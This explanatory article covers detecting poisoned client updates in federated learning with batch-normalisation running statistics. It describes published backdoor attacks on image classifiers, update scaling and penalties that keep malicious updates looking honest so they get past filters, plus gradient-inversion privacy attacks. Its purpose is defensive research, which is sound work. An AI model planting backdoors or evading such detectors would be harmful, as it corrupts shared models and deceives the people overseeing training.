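# Using batch-normalisation running statistics to detect anomalous client updates in federated learning

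## Federated training, poisoned updates and what batch normalisation stores

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. The server never receives the data. This helps privacy, but it also means the server has to take each contribution largely on trust. A client that trained on corrupted or deliberately doctored examples sends back the same kind of long list of numbers as any other client.

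Some of the numbers in a client's update may reveal that the client is malicious. Many image-recognition networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and keep a running record of their mean and variance. A client that returns its trained model usually returns this record too, and the record is a crude summary of the data the client trained on. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) introduces BNGuard, a detector that uses this record to try to identify malicious clients and discard their contributions.

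### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who worked at Google and had phones in mind. They named it federated averaging. It runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a list of numbers θ. Each client then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own examples: it takes a small batch, works out how to change each weight so as to reduce the model's error on that batch, changes the weights slightly, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes through its data, client i has its own version of the model, θᵢ. The client update is the difference between the two:

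Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ

The server averages the updates from the n clients and adds the average to the global model:

new θ = θ + (1/n) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

Suppose one weight in the global model is 0.50 and three clients return 0.53, 0.49 and 0.54. Their updates for that weight are +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average is +0.02, and the new global value is 0.52. The server does this for every weight and starts the next round. Clients can send whole models or only updates, since the server holds θ and can compute either from the other. McMahan and colleagues count clients with more data more heavily in the average, while Xu and colleagues use the plain average above.

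Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't generally give a working network. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the averaged model performed badly. When the two models had started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. Federated averaging depends on this effect, so every client begins the round from the same θ.

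Clients' datasets also differ. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, and no single phone holds a representative sample of everyone's pictures. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). It makes bad updates harder to detect, because honest clients' updates also differ from one another.

### Poisoned updates

McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates but said the problem was beyond the scope of their work. Many papers have since studied it under the name poisoning, which covers any attack on a model during training. The attacks differ in what the attacker wants.

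An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at everything. One crude method is label flipping, in which the attacker trains on examples with wrong labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that untargeted attacks usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures, and that in federated learning they usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. Averaging the clients' updates helps the defender. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites experiments in which mislabelled data did little harm because the honest updates may have diluted it.

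A backdoor is harder to notice. It is planted behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a whole input or a pattern within one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a small patch on it as a speed limit. *FAROS* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, attributes their stealth to this normal behaviour on clean inputs. A server that tests the global model on ordinary images will find nothing wrong, because it doesn't know which trigger to test for.

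The trigger need not be a patch. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an early demonstration of the problem, describes a model that classifies every car that has a racing stripe as a bird. Xu and colleagues go further by using out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning inputs from a different source than the main task's data. Their malicious clients mix handwritten digits into a training set of photographs and give all the digits one label from the photograph task, so the digits are both the poison and the trigger.

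An attacker who controls a client in a federated system also has more freedom than one who can only tamper with data, because they can change the client's training procedure and edit the finished model before sending it. In an average over 20 clients, each update counts for one twentieth, so a client can cancel the division by multiplying its update by 20. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to make their backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 when they poisoned only the data.

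Inflated updates are easy to spot, though. When Xu and colleagues tried this kind of scaling, two existing filters, which compare updates by size or direction, blocked all of them. An attacker can respond by training a malicious model whose update stays close to an honest one in both size and direction. Xu and colleagues built such an attack before they built their detector, and it got past the filters often enough to plant the backdoor.

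It is less clear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. The documented cases it lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-classification service, none of which is a federated system.

### Batch normalisation on one channel

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the image matches the filter and low values elsewhere. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed rescaling each channel during training so that its values keep a stable mean and spread while the earlier layers change. With this addition and some retuned settings, their image classifier matched the original's accuracy in about one fourteenth of the training steps.

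Take one channel and a batch that yields only four values: 2, 4, 4 and 6. The layer first computes their mean, 4, and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean: (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. It then subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the square root of the variance:

x̂ = (x − batch mean) / √(batch variance + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The four values become roughly −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, with mean 0 and variance 1. Forcing every channel into that range could limit what the network can express, so the layer finishes by applying a scale γ and a shift δ:

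y = γ × x̂ + δ

With γ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, the outputs are about −1.62, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.62. (Ioffe and Szegedy write the shift δ as β, but we use β for something else below.) A real batch has far more than four values per channel, because the layer pools every position in every image. For 128 images and a 32-by-32 feature map, the layer reduces 131,072 values per channel to one mean and one variance.

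This works in training, where images arrive in batches. At inference, when the finished model classifies new images, the answer for one image shouldn't depend on which other images happen to arrive with it. The layer therefore needs a fixed mean and variance, and it gets them by keeping a running version of each during training. After every batch it applies the rule that Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning*, write with β as the weight of the newest batch:

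new = (1 − β) × old + β × batch value

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, sets β to 0.1 by default and starts the running mean at 0 and the running variance at 1 (*Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*). PyTorch's name for β is "momentum", but it is different from an optimiser's momentum.

Suppose the stored mean is 3.0 and the stored variance 2.0 when the batch above arrives. The new running mean is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. The layer normalises with the variance computed above, but to update the stored variance it divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of values, which gives 8/3, or about 2.67. The new running variance is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.67 ≈ 2.07. With thousands of values per batch, the two batch variances are practically the same.

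Each batch changes the running statistics only a little, but the weight of the starting values after k batches is 0.9^k, which falls to 35% after 10 batches and below 1% after 44. A client that trains on a few dozen batches in a round therefore sends back running statistics that come almost entirely from its own data, whatever values the server sent it.

### Learned numbers and recorded numbers

Each channel in a batch normalisation layer has a scale, a shift, a running mean and a running variance. Gradient descent learns the scale and shift as it learns any other weight, by adjusting them to reduce the model's error. The layer records the running mean and variance from the data passing through it, without using gradient descent. During training, it normalises with the current batch's mean and variance, so a bad running mean has no effect on the training error. At inference, it uses the stored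 values instead, and a bad running mean can then make the model's predictions worse.

PyTorch's *Buffer* documentation describes the running mean as part of a layer's state but not as one of its parameters, the library's word for numbers that training adjusts. In *Saving and Loading Models*, Inkawhich (2018) explains that the state dictionary, the standard package for saving a model, holds both the learnable parameters and stored buffers such as the running mean. For a batch normalisation layer, PyTorch lists the scale and shift (named "weight" and "bias"), the running mean, the running variance and a count of the batches so far.

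In the introductory PyTorch tutorial for Flower, a software framework for federated learning, clients return this whole package. If the network contains batch normalisation, the server therefore receives each client's running statistics without an extra request. A program that sent only the parameters would leave them out. Guerraoui and colleagues say that off-the-shelf federated software averages the running statistics across clients like everything else, which biases the variance when clients' data differ.

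### Four measures of a defence

Two of the measures in this field describe the global model. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of trigger inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. A defence should keep main-task accuracy high and attack success rate low. The attack success rate doesn't have to be zero, because a ten-class model that guesses at random on trigger inputs will assign about 10% of them to the target class.

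The other two measures describe the filter, the step at which the server decides which updates to average. Honest acceptance rate is the share of honest updates that the filter keeps, and malicious acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that it keeps. An experimenter can calculate both because they planted the malicious clients, but the operator of a real system can't because they don't know which clients are malicious.

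In the BNGuard paper, Xu and colleagues count an honest update as a "positive". Security researchers often count an attack as the positive instead, so a false positive usually means a false alarm about someone innocent. In this paper, the "true positive rate" is the rate at which honest updates are accepted, and the "false positive rate" is the rate at which malicious updates are accepted.

If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and a filter keeps 15 of the 16 honest updates and 1 of the 4 malicious ones, its true positive rate is 94% and its false positive rate is 25% under the paper's convention, which treats honest updates as positives. If malicious updates are the positives instead, the same filter has a true positive rate of 75%, because it removed 3 of the 4 malicious updates, and a false positive rate of 6%, because it removed 1 of the 16 honest ones.

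## Why unusual training data changes the running mean and variance

If a client mixes handwritten digits into its training photographs, a batch normalisation layer computes each channel's running mean and variance from both. The size of the resulting shift can be calculated exactly, and depends on the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, here the digits, and on how differently the channel responds to them than to the photographs.

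### Two sources in one channel

Suppose a share ρ of a channel's values comes from foreign images and the rest from honest ones. The honest values have mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the foreign values have mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². The mean of the mixture is a weighted average:

mean = (1 − ρ)μ₁ + ρμ₂

The variance takes one more step. Any variance equals the average of the squared values minus the square of their average, so the squared values average σ₁² + μ₁² in the honest data and σ₂² + μ₂² in the foreign data. Weight these by 1 − ρ and ρ, subtract the square of the mixture's mean, and the terms collect into:

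variance = (1 − ρ)σ₁² + ρσ₂² + ρ(1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The first two terms average the spread inside each source. The last term comes from the gap between the sources.

The malicious clients of Xu and colleagues replace 30% of their photographs with digits by default, so take ρ = 0.3. Suppose that in some channel the photographs give values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the digits give values with mean −2 and variance 0.25. Then:

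mean = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6

variance = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 2² = 0.7 + 0.075 + 0.84 = 1.615

An honest client would have recorded a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The digits vary less than the photographs but still raise the variance, because more than half of the new variance comes from the difference between the two means. Foreign images leave a channel's mean and variance unchanged only if they match the honest images in both, with μ₂ = μ₁ and σ₂² = σ₁².

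The variance formula assumes that the client shuffles its data, so that each batch holds both kinds of image. The layer averages variances computed within single batches, so if every batch held only photographs or only digits, the gap between the two kinds would not add to the running variance, which would hover around 0.7 + 0.075 = 0.775. The running mean would still hover around −0.6.

Federated learning helps the defender because the server receives each client's statistics separately. Suppose 4 of 20 equally large clients each replace 30% of their data with foreign images. If a single network were trained on everyone's data together, only 6% of the images would be foreign, and the running mean and variance for this channel would be about −0.12 and 1.18. In federated learning, the server instead receives a mean of −0.6 and a variance of 1.615 from each of the four malicious clients.

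### What the first layer records

We can explain why a first-layer channel responds differently to digits without considering what the network has learned to recognise. A filter in that layer covers a small patch of the image, say 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which makes 27 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If x is the list of numbers and w the list of weights, the output is w·x. Many networks omit the added constant (a bias) here because batch normalisation would subtract it again.

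Now let m be the average patch over the client's images and S the covariance matrix of the patches, the table of how each pair of numbers in a patch varies together. For a fixed filter, the channel's mean and variance are:

mean = w·m

variance = wᵀSw

The second expression multiplies each covariance in the table by the two corresponding weights and sums the results. A bias would add a constant to the mean without changing the variance.

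An example with two neighbouring greyscale pixels shows how this works, with black as 0 and white as 1. Suppose each pixel in the photographs has mean 0.5 and variance 0.06, and the two have covariance 0.05 because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. In the foreign images, a tenth of the pixels are white and the rest are black, so each pixel has mean 0.1 and variance 0.09. Suppose the covariance there is 0.06.

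Depending on a channel's filter, foreign images can change both its running mean and its running variance, or only the variance. The output of a blurring filter with weights 0.5 and 0.5 has mean 0.5 and variance 0.055 on the photographs, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.075 on the foreign images. With 30% foreign images, the mixture formulas give a mean of 0.38 and a variance of about 0.095. The output of an edge filter with weights 1 and −1 has mean 0 on both sources, so its running mean doesn't change. Its variance is 0.02 on the photographs and 0.06 on the foreign images, which gives 0.032 for the same mixture.

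The filter also changes a little with every batch, so the stored mean is a weighted average of w·m over the filters of recent batches. For any given filter, the client's images affect the stored mean and variance only through their patch mean m and covariance S. Images with the same m and S as honest clients' images would therefore leave the first layer's statistics unchanged, however strange their content. The striped-car images that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as a trigger are ordinary photographs, so their m and S are probably close to those of honest images.

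### Whole images, small patches and wrong labels

Whole foreign images are easier to detect because every patch in them comes from the foreign source. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) measured how well batch statistics distinguish image sources, with no attacker involved. They fed a trained image classifier batches of 64 images from either Caltech-256, a research dataset, or Bing image searches, with both collections covering the same categories of object. A linear classifier given the means and variances of all channels in a layer could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, and their plots show separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers.

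The network was the same for both collections, so differences in weights can't explain the result. But each batch came from only one source. A malicious client mixes its sources, and its weights drift from other clients' weights as it trains.

Xu and colleagues tested an attack that keeps a malicious update close to an honest one in size and direction. They took the running statistics of each client's first batch normalisation layer and reduced them to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. When plotted, honest and malicious clients formed separate clusters on both CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

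That attack adds two penalties to the training error. Gradient descent reduces them by adjusting the weights, so the penalties can affect the running statistics only indirectly, while the digits still pass through the layer in every batch. This probably explains why the attack didn't hide the change in the running statistics, even though it hid the update so well.

A small patch is a much harder case. Take a 3-by-3 trigger on a 32-by-32 image. It covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.9%. A 3-by-3 filter touches the trigger from 25 positions, provided the trigger isn't at the edge, so 25 of the 1,024 values in the feature map can change. If 30% of the client's images carry the trigger, the affected share of the channel's values is:

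0.3 × 25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0073

So ρ is 0.7% instead of 30%. With the same means and variances as before, the running mean moves from 0 to −0.015 and the running variance from 1 to 1.02. To match the −0.6 that whole images produced, the affected values would have to average −82, or 82 standard deviations from the honest mean. The variance is easier to move because it depends on the square of the gap between the affected and honest means. Affected values about nine standard deviations out would raise it to 1.6. An edge filter that barely responds to smooth photographs might produce a few values that large on a high-contrast black-and-white patch, so a patch could show up in the variance of a few channels. In most channels the change would be very small.

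Wrong labels don't change the images. If a client relabels its dogs as cats, m and S stay the same, and the first batch of the round produces the same statistics as it would with correct labels. After that, the wrong labels lead to different weight changes, so the client's filters drift away from those of an honest client and the statistics change too. This effect can build up over a long round of training. But label flipping affects the running statistics only through the weights, so a server looking for it might do better to examine the weights directly.

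### Backdoor channels in a centrally trained network

Patches had already shown up in running statistics three years before BNGuard, despite the discouraging patch arithmetic. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied centralised training, in which one party trains one network on one poisoned dataset. They compared how each channel responded to clean images and to the same kind of images with a trigger. The two sets of values nearly coincided in most channels, but in a few the values from triggered images formed a separate peak.

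These channels exist because the network has learned the trigger. A position in a deep layer depends on a large part of the image, so a patch that touches 25 positions in the first layer can affect many more in later layers. Training also favours a channel that responds strongly to the patch, because that response produces the output the attacker wants. Both the share of affected values and the gap between the means can therefore be far larger in such a channel than in the first layer.

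Zheng and colleagues turn this into an assumption that the values in every channel follow a mixture of two bell curves, with weight 1 − ρ on the clean curve and ρ on the triggered one. They assume that the two curves have almost the same mean in ordinary channels and very different means in backdoor channels. They base this on their observations and say that their methods work only when it holds. The assumption does not quite match what batch normalisation records, because it is defined on the highest value in each image's feature map, while batch normalisation records the mean and variance of all the values in the map. A trigger that produces one sharp peak would change the highest value far more than the average.

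Their defender has the finished network and a small set of clean images, but none of the poisoned ones. The defender runs the clean images through the network, computes each channel's mean and variance, and compares these with the stored values. If the network trained on poisoned data, the stored values describe the mixture, and in a backdoor channel they should disagree with the clean ones. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two bell curves it has a simple form:

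D = ln(stored σ / clean σ) + (clean σ² + (clean μ − stored μ)²) / (2 × stored σ²) − 1/2

In the earlier example, the stored mean and variance are −0.6 and 1.615, and the clean ones are 0 and 1. The logarithm is 0.24 and the fraction is 1.36 / 3.23 = 0.42, so D = 0.24 + 0.42 − 0.5 = 0.16.

The defender then prunes every channel whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, by setting the channel's filter weights to zero. On CIFAR-10, u was 3. The method requires no retraining, and with 500 images the whole procedure took 0.39 seconds, compared with 12 to 26 seconds for the older methods in the comparison.

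For the CIFAR-10 tests, Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, with 10% of the training images poisoned, and gave the defender 500 clean images. They ran seven attacks:

| Trigger | Main-task accuracy before → after pruning | Attack success rate before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, one target class | 93.9% → 93.6% | 100.0% → 1.6% |
| 3×3 patch, each class shifted to the next | 94.6% → 94.3% | 93.9% → 0.7% |
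| Patch on images whose labels look correct | 95.0% → 94.1% | 98.8% → 7.0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 94.1% → 94.1% | 99.7% → 3.4% |
| Second image blended in | 94.2% → 94.2% | 99.6% → 2.7% |
| Artificial reflection | 94.2% → 93.7% | 98.4% → 6.5% |
| Different trigger for each image | 93.9% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 0.6% |

The paper's text gives attack success as below 1%, but this method achieved that for only two of the seven attacks. It still greatly reduced the success of the other five, without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the method reduced the success rate of six of the seven attacks to 1.6% or lower, but the reflection attack still succeeded 24% of the time.

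Very few channels are involved. On CIFAR-10, pruning 3 of the network's roughly 4,800 channels was enough to push attack success below 10% for the one-target patch, and pruning 2 was enough for the blended image. The patch with correct-looking labels was the exception and required pruning 71.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of clean images from 10 to 500. Ten were enough to disable the patch, correct-label and blended attacks. More images made the results steadier but no better on average, except against reflections, where the method clearly needed more than ten. The researchers suggest that reflections move a channel's values less, which makes the two parts of the mixture harder to tell apart. A federated server, however, may not have even ten clean images.

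### When the poisoned share is small

The divergence shrinks much faster than the share of poisoned data, ρ. In the example channel it is 0.16 at ρ = 30%, 0.03 at 10% and 0.0004 at 1%. This happens because, for small shares, the mean and variance shift roughly in proportion to ρ, and the divergence depends on the square of those shifts.

Tests on real networks also show a weakening, but a less regular one. After pruning, the reflection attack succeeded 6.5% of the time with 10% of the images poisoned, 2% with 5% poisoned, and 21% with 1% poisoned. The correct-label attack's success rate rose from 7% to 12% when its share fell from 10% to 5%, and at 1% the attack failed even without a defence. A trained network can compensate for scarce poison by developing a channel that reacts more strongly to the trigger. This would keep the gap large as ρ falls, an effect the fixed-gap arithmetic leaves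 out.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), an independent comparison, supports this. It tested this pruning method alongside fifteen other defences, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned, and found that the method's performance varied from attack to attack. It attributes this to the distributions inside the network, which change with both the poisoned share and the trigger. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that two other pruning methods lost more main-task accuracy as the poisoned share fell. It conjectures that backdoor channels are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones when there is less poisoned data.

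An attacker can also reduce the gap directly by training the network to produce similar internal values for clean and triggered images. Against two published attacks of this kind, the pruning method lowered attack success from 98% and 100% to 36% and 37%, a much worse result than any in the CIFAR-10 table. These attacks also lowered main-task accuracy, which was about 88% and 92% before pruning, compared with around 94% for the other poisoned networks.

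### Cancelling the shift

If a trigger works by shifting the values in some channels, subtracting that shift should cancel the trigger's effect. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* by editing the stored statistics of poisoned networks.

In the simplest case, a trigger adds the same pattern ε to every input of a single layer, which changes a filter's output from w·x to w·x + w·ε. If the stored mean also rises by w·ε, the layer subtracts exactly what the trigger added, and later layers receive the same values as they would for a clean input. Li and colleagues prove a more general result for a small network with two classes and normally distributed inputs. As the stored statistics move from the corrected values back to the original ones, the network classifies fewer triggered inputs correctly. The proof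 assumes that the classifier is right more than half the time on each class, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones.

A real defender doesn't know the trigger ε, so Li and colleagues first estimate it with an existing detector, which searches for a small change that pushes clean images into one class. They add this estimate to the clean images and adjust the stored means and variances until each channel's values look like those of the unaltered images. In ResNet-18, this changes fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves the roughly 11 million learned parameters unchanged.

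On CIFAR-10, correcting the network with 1,000 clean images reduced attack success for a one-target patch from 96% to 1.4%. The corrected network classified 88% of triggered images correctly, close to its ordinary accuracy of 90%. Across six kinds of trigger, each tested with one target class and with shifted classes, attack success after correction averaged at most 2.3%. With only 100 clean images, attack success was 1.9% for the patch and 13% for a blended picture of Hello Kitty.

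This is good evidence that a backdoor's effect inside the network is largely a change in the mean and spread of its channels, because adjusting statistics of the kind batch normalisation stores is enough to cancel it. It is weaker evidence that a detector could identify a poisoned network from the stored statistics alone, because the method finds the attack by reconstructing the trigger and changes the statistics only afterwards.

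### A few channels or most of a layer

A learned backdoor trigger changes the running statistics of a few channels, which can be at any depth. Foreign images change the input itself, so they can shift the statistics of many first-layer channels at once, before the network has learned anything about them. Xu and colleagues use only the first layer's statistics. Their comparison of layers supports that choice, but it used foreign images, so it doesn't show which layers a server should check for a small trigger patch.

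The difference also affects what a defender should compare. Zheng's pruning rule looks for channels that stand out from the rest of their layer. If some channels in a layer shift equally and the others don't shift at all, the rule with u = 3 prunes the shifted channels only if they make up less than a tenth of the layer. In a layer of 64 channels, it would prune 6 shifted channels, but 7 would raise the layer's mean and standard deviation so much that it would prune none. A rule like this would miss foreign images that shift half of the first layer's channels, however large the shift. To find them, a server has to compare the same layer across clients.

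## Checking whether a federated system can use the signal

A server can compare a layer's running statistics across clients only if it receives them from each client, and in many federated systems it doesn't. Some networks keep no running statistics, some clients don't send them, and some servers receive only the sum of all updates. An engineer can check for each of these problems before writing any detection code.

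### Networks without running statistics

A network can use layer or group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes a mean and variance across the features of a single example, and group normalisation computes them across a group of channels in a single image. Neither depends on the rest of the batch, so the layer does the same calculation in training and at inference and doesn't need to store running statistics. A client that trains such a network returns a learned scale and shift but no running mean or variance.

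This excludes most transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, because they use layer normalisation. It also excludes many convolutional networks used in federated learning. Wang, Shi and Chang (2023), in *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, describe findings that batch normalisation can significantly harm federated training when clients' data differ, and some engineers now refuse to use it. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes a system that uses group normalisation instead, with an automated test that checks the model contains no batch normalisation layers. According to the paper, clients with different mixes of engine faults build up different running statistics, and averaging these damages the model even when every client is honest. BNGuard relies on the same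 sensitivity of running statistics to clients' data.

A network's name isn't enough to tell whether it uses batch normalisation. Xu and colleagues tested BNGuard on a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, while *How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 with group normalisation on the same dataset, CIFAR-10.

Batch normalisation is probably out of favour but still in use, mainly in convolutional image networks. It is hard to say how common it is, because a proper count of deployed federated systems doesn't seem to exist. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, call it outdated in modern networks and say that federated systems commonly avoid it. This claim supports their argument that a data-stealing attack that depends on batch normalisation is impractical, but their own experiments used a ResNet-18 that has it. YOLOv8, a family of object detectors, also trains with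 it, according to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*.

Even a network with batch normalisation gives no signal if clients train it with frozen statistics, because every client then returns the same running mean and variance that the server sent, whatever its data. Valadi and colleagues note that RetinaNet and DETR, two other object detectors, are usually fine-tuned this way. FixBN, a federated method that freezes the statistics partway through training, would remove the signal from that point on.

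### Clients that keep their statistics

Some federated methods deliberately keep the running statistics on the client. The best known is *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which is meant for settings such as hospitals with different scanners or cars driving through different scenery. Each client keeps its own batch normalisation layers, including the scale, shift, running mean and running variance, so it can normalise its own kind of image. The server averages only the rest of the network.

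FedBN can improve accuracy. In one test, four clients held pictures of the same ten kinds of object from four sources. Average accuracy was 70.5% with FedBN, 65.1% when clients trained alone, and 62.7% with ordinary federated averaging. On a task of diagnosing autism from brain scans, FedBN beat federated averaging by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points at three of four medical institutions and did worse by 2.1 points at the fourth.

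An operator whose clients use different cameras or scanners therefore has a good reason to choose FedBN and give up this detector. The detector may be less useful in this setting anyway, because honest clients with unusual equipment can also have unusual statistics. As a compromise, clients could keep using their own batch-normalisation layers but send the server a copy of the first one's running statistics for inspection, which is only 128 numbers for a layer with 64 channels. This arrangement appears to be untested.

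### Secure aggregation

Xu and colleagues assume that the server can read each client's update. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols, is designed to prevent this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

One common design uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose clients A, B and C have running means of 0, 0 and −0.6 in some channel. A and B agree on a random number, say 7, which A adds to its value and B subtracts. B and C do the same with 4, and A and C with 2:

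A sends 0 + 7 + 2 = 9

B sends 0 − 7 + 4 = −3

C sends −0.6 − 4 − 2 = −6.6

The server adds these and gets −0.6, the correct total. It can compute the average, −0.2, for the new global model, but it can't tell that the whole shift came from C.

The problem extends beyond batch normalisation. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks that use several clients, points out that secure aggregation removes the signal from individual updates on which most server-side filters depend. An operator who wants both secure aggregation and the batch-normalisation check could have clients send their first-layer statistics unmasked alongside the masked update. But a malicious client could then send honest-looking statistics unmasked and its real ones in the masked update, and the server could check only whether the totals matched.

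### How many batches the statistics remember

With β = 0.1, the values that the server sent keep a weight of 0.9^k after k batches, so the client returns:

returned value = 0.9^k × old value + (1 − 0.9^k) × client average

Here the client average is an average over the client's own batches that gives recent ones more weight. The number of batches depends on how much data the client has. Xu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among either 20 or 100 clients and had each train for two epochs, or passes through its data. The figures below assume batches of 64, the size Lian and colleagues use, also with two local epochs. With 20 clients, each has about 2,500 images and trains on about 78 batches, so the old value keeps a weight of only 0.03%. With 100 clients, each has about 500 images and trains on about 16 batches, so the old value keeps a weight of 18.5%.

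A remainder of 18.5% isn't a serious problem. Every client starts from the same old value, so the remainder shrinks the differences between clients without hiding them, and BNGuard still worked in the test with 100 clients. If the old mean was 0 and a client's own data average −0.6, the client returns −0.49 after 16 batches but only −0.11 after two. If the other clients had trained for longer, a client that stopped after two batches could look more normal than it was.

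The server can correct for this, because it knows the old value:

client average = (returned value − 0.9^k × old value) / (1 − 0.9^k)

The server can read k from the batch count that PyTorch stores beside the running statistics, although a malicious client could change that count. The server also needs the right β. With β = 0.01, the old value would still have a weight of 46% after 78 batches.

Longer training removes the old value from a client's running mean, but beyond a certain point it doesn't make the mean less noisy. With β = 0.1, the newest batch has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on. If the batches are independent, the running mean is still about as noisy as a plain average of (2 − β)/β = 19 batches, even after a hundred epochs.

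That is 1,216 images for batches of 64, but only 152 for batches of 8. If 30% of a malicious client's images are digits, the share of digits in a random sample typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction for 1,216 images and 3.7 points for 152. If the digits' mean is 2 below that of the photographs, this variation alone moves the running mean by about 0.03 with batches of 64 and 0.07 with batches of 8. Neither would hide a shift of −0.6, but either could hide the shift of −0.015 that a small trigger patch produced in the earlier example.

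Larger batches reduce the noise but also mean fewer batches per epoch. At the extreme, a client that treats its whole dataset as one batch and takes a single training step returns running statistics that are still 90% the old value. The correction formula also works in this case, but the privacy problem is most severe here.

### What the statistics reveal about private data

The running statistics describe data that federated learning is meant to keep private, and they can help an attacker reconstruct a client's training images. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker starts with guessed images, often random noise, and calculates the update a client would have produced from them. The attacker then adjusts the images until this update resembles the one the client sent. With the batch normalisation statistics, the attacker can also adjust the images to match the client's mean and variance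 in every channel.

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that the code for a leading attack assumed the attacker knew the exact mean and variance of the private batch. When the attacker had only the final running statistics, reconstructions of 16 small photographs lost detail, and a single high-resolution photograph became unrecognisable. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) then introduced an attack for clients whose running statistics change during training, as they normally do. The attack worked against clients the paper classed as high-risk and became harder as clients trained for more steps.

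Valadi and colleagues show that after a single training step, the server can recover the batch's exact mean from the old and new running means, as 10 × new − 9 × old. In the first worked example of batch normalisation above, the running mean went from 3.0 to 3.1, so the formula gives 31 − 27 = 4, the batch's actual mean. A similar calculation recovers the variance.

They tested how much this helps on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using a similarity score on which 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Against a ResNet-18 that places batch normalisation before each convolution, the attack scored 0.054 with the exact statistics and 0.030 with the running statistics as sent. Without any statistics from the client, it scored 0.040 using substitutes from other images, although the researchers chose the substitutes that worked best. All the scores are low, but the best reconstructions kept recognisable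 structure. Against a ResNet-18 with the original order, where batch normalisation follows the convolution, no version of the attack produced meaningful images. Choosing this second network would therefore have protected the images more than withholding the statistics.

Most of the modern classifiers and object detectors in the study resisted reconstruction under normal training, even when the client trained on a single image. But Valadi and colleagues exclude medical imaging from this conclusion, because its small networks and low-resolution images often resemble the set-ups that proved vulnerable. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) argue in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* that the statistics of medical datasets leak more about patients, because images within a dataset tend to look alike, which makes the statistics more stable. Their defence adds noise to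 clients' training images, which would also alter the running statistics that a detector needs.

Other attacks solve for the images directly instead of guessing them gradually. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images just by observing an honestly trained network. It needs an update from a single training step, and the result concerns updates in general, so it isn't evidence that running statistics leak. But it shows how much a server can learn if it sees each client's update separately.

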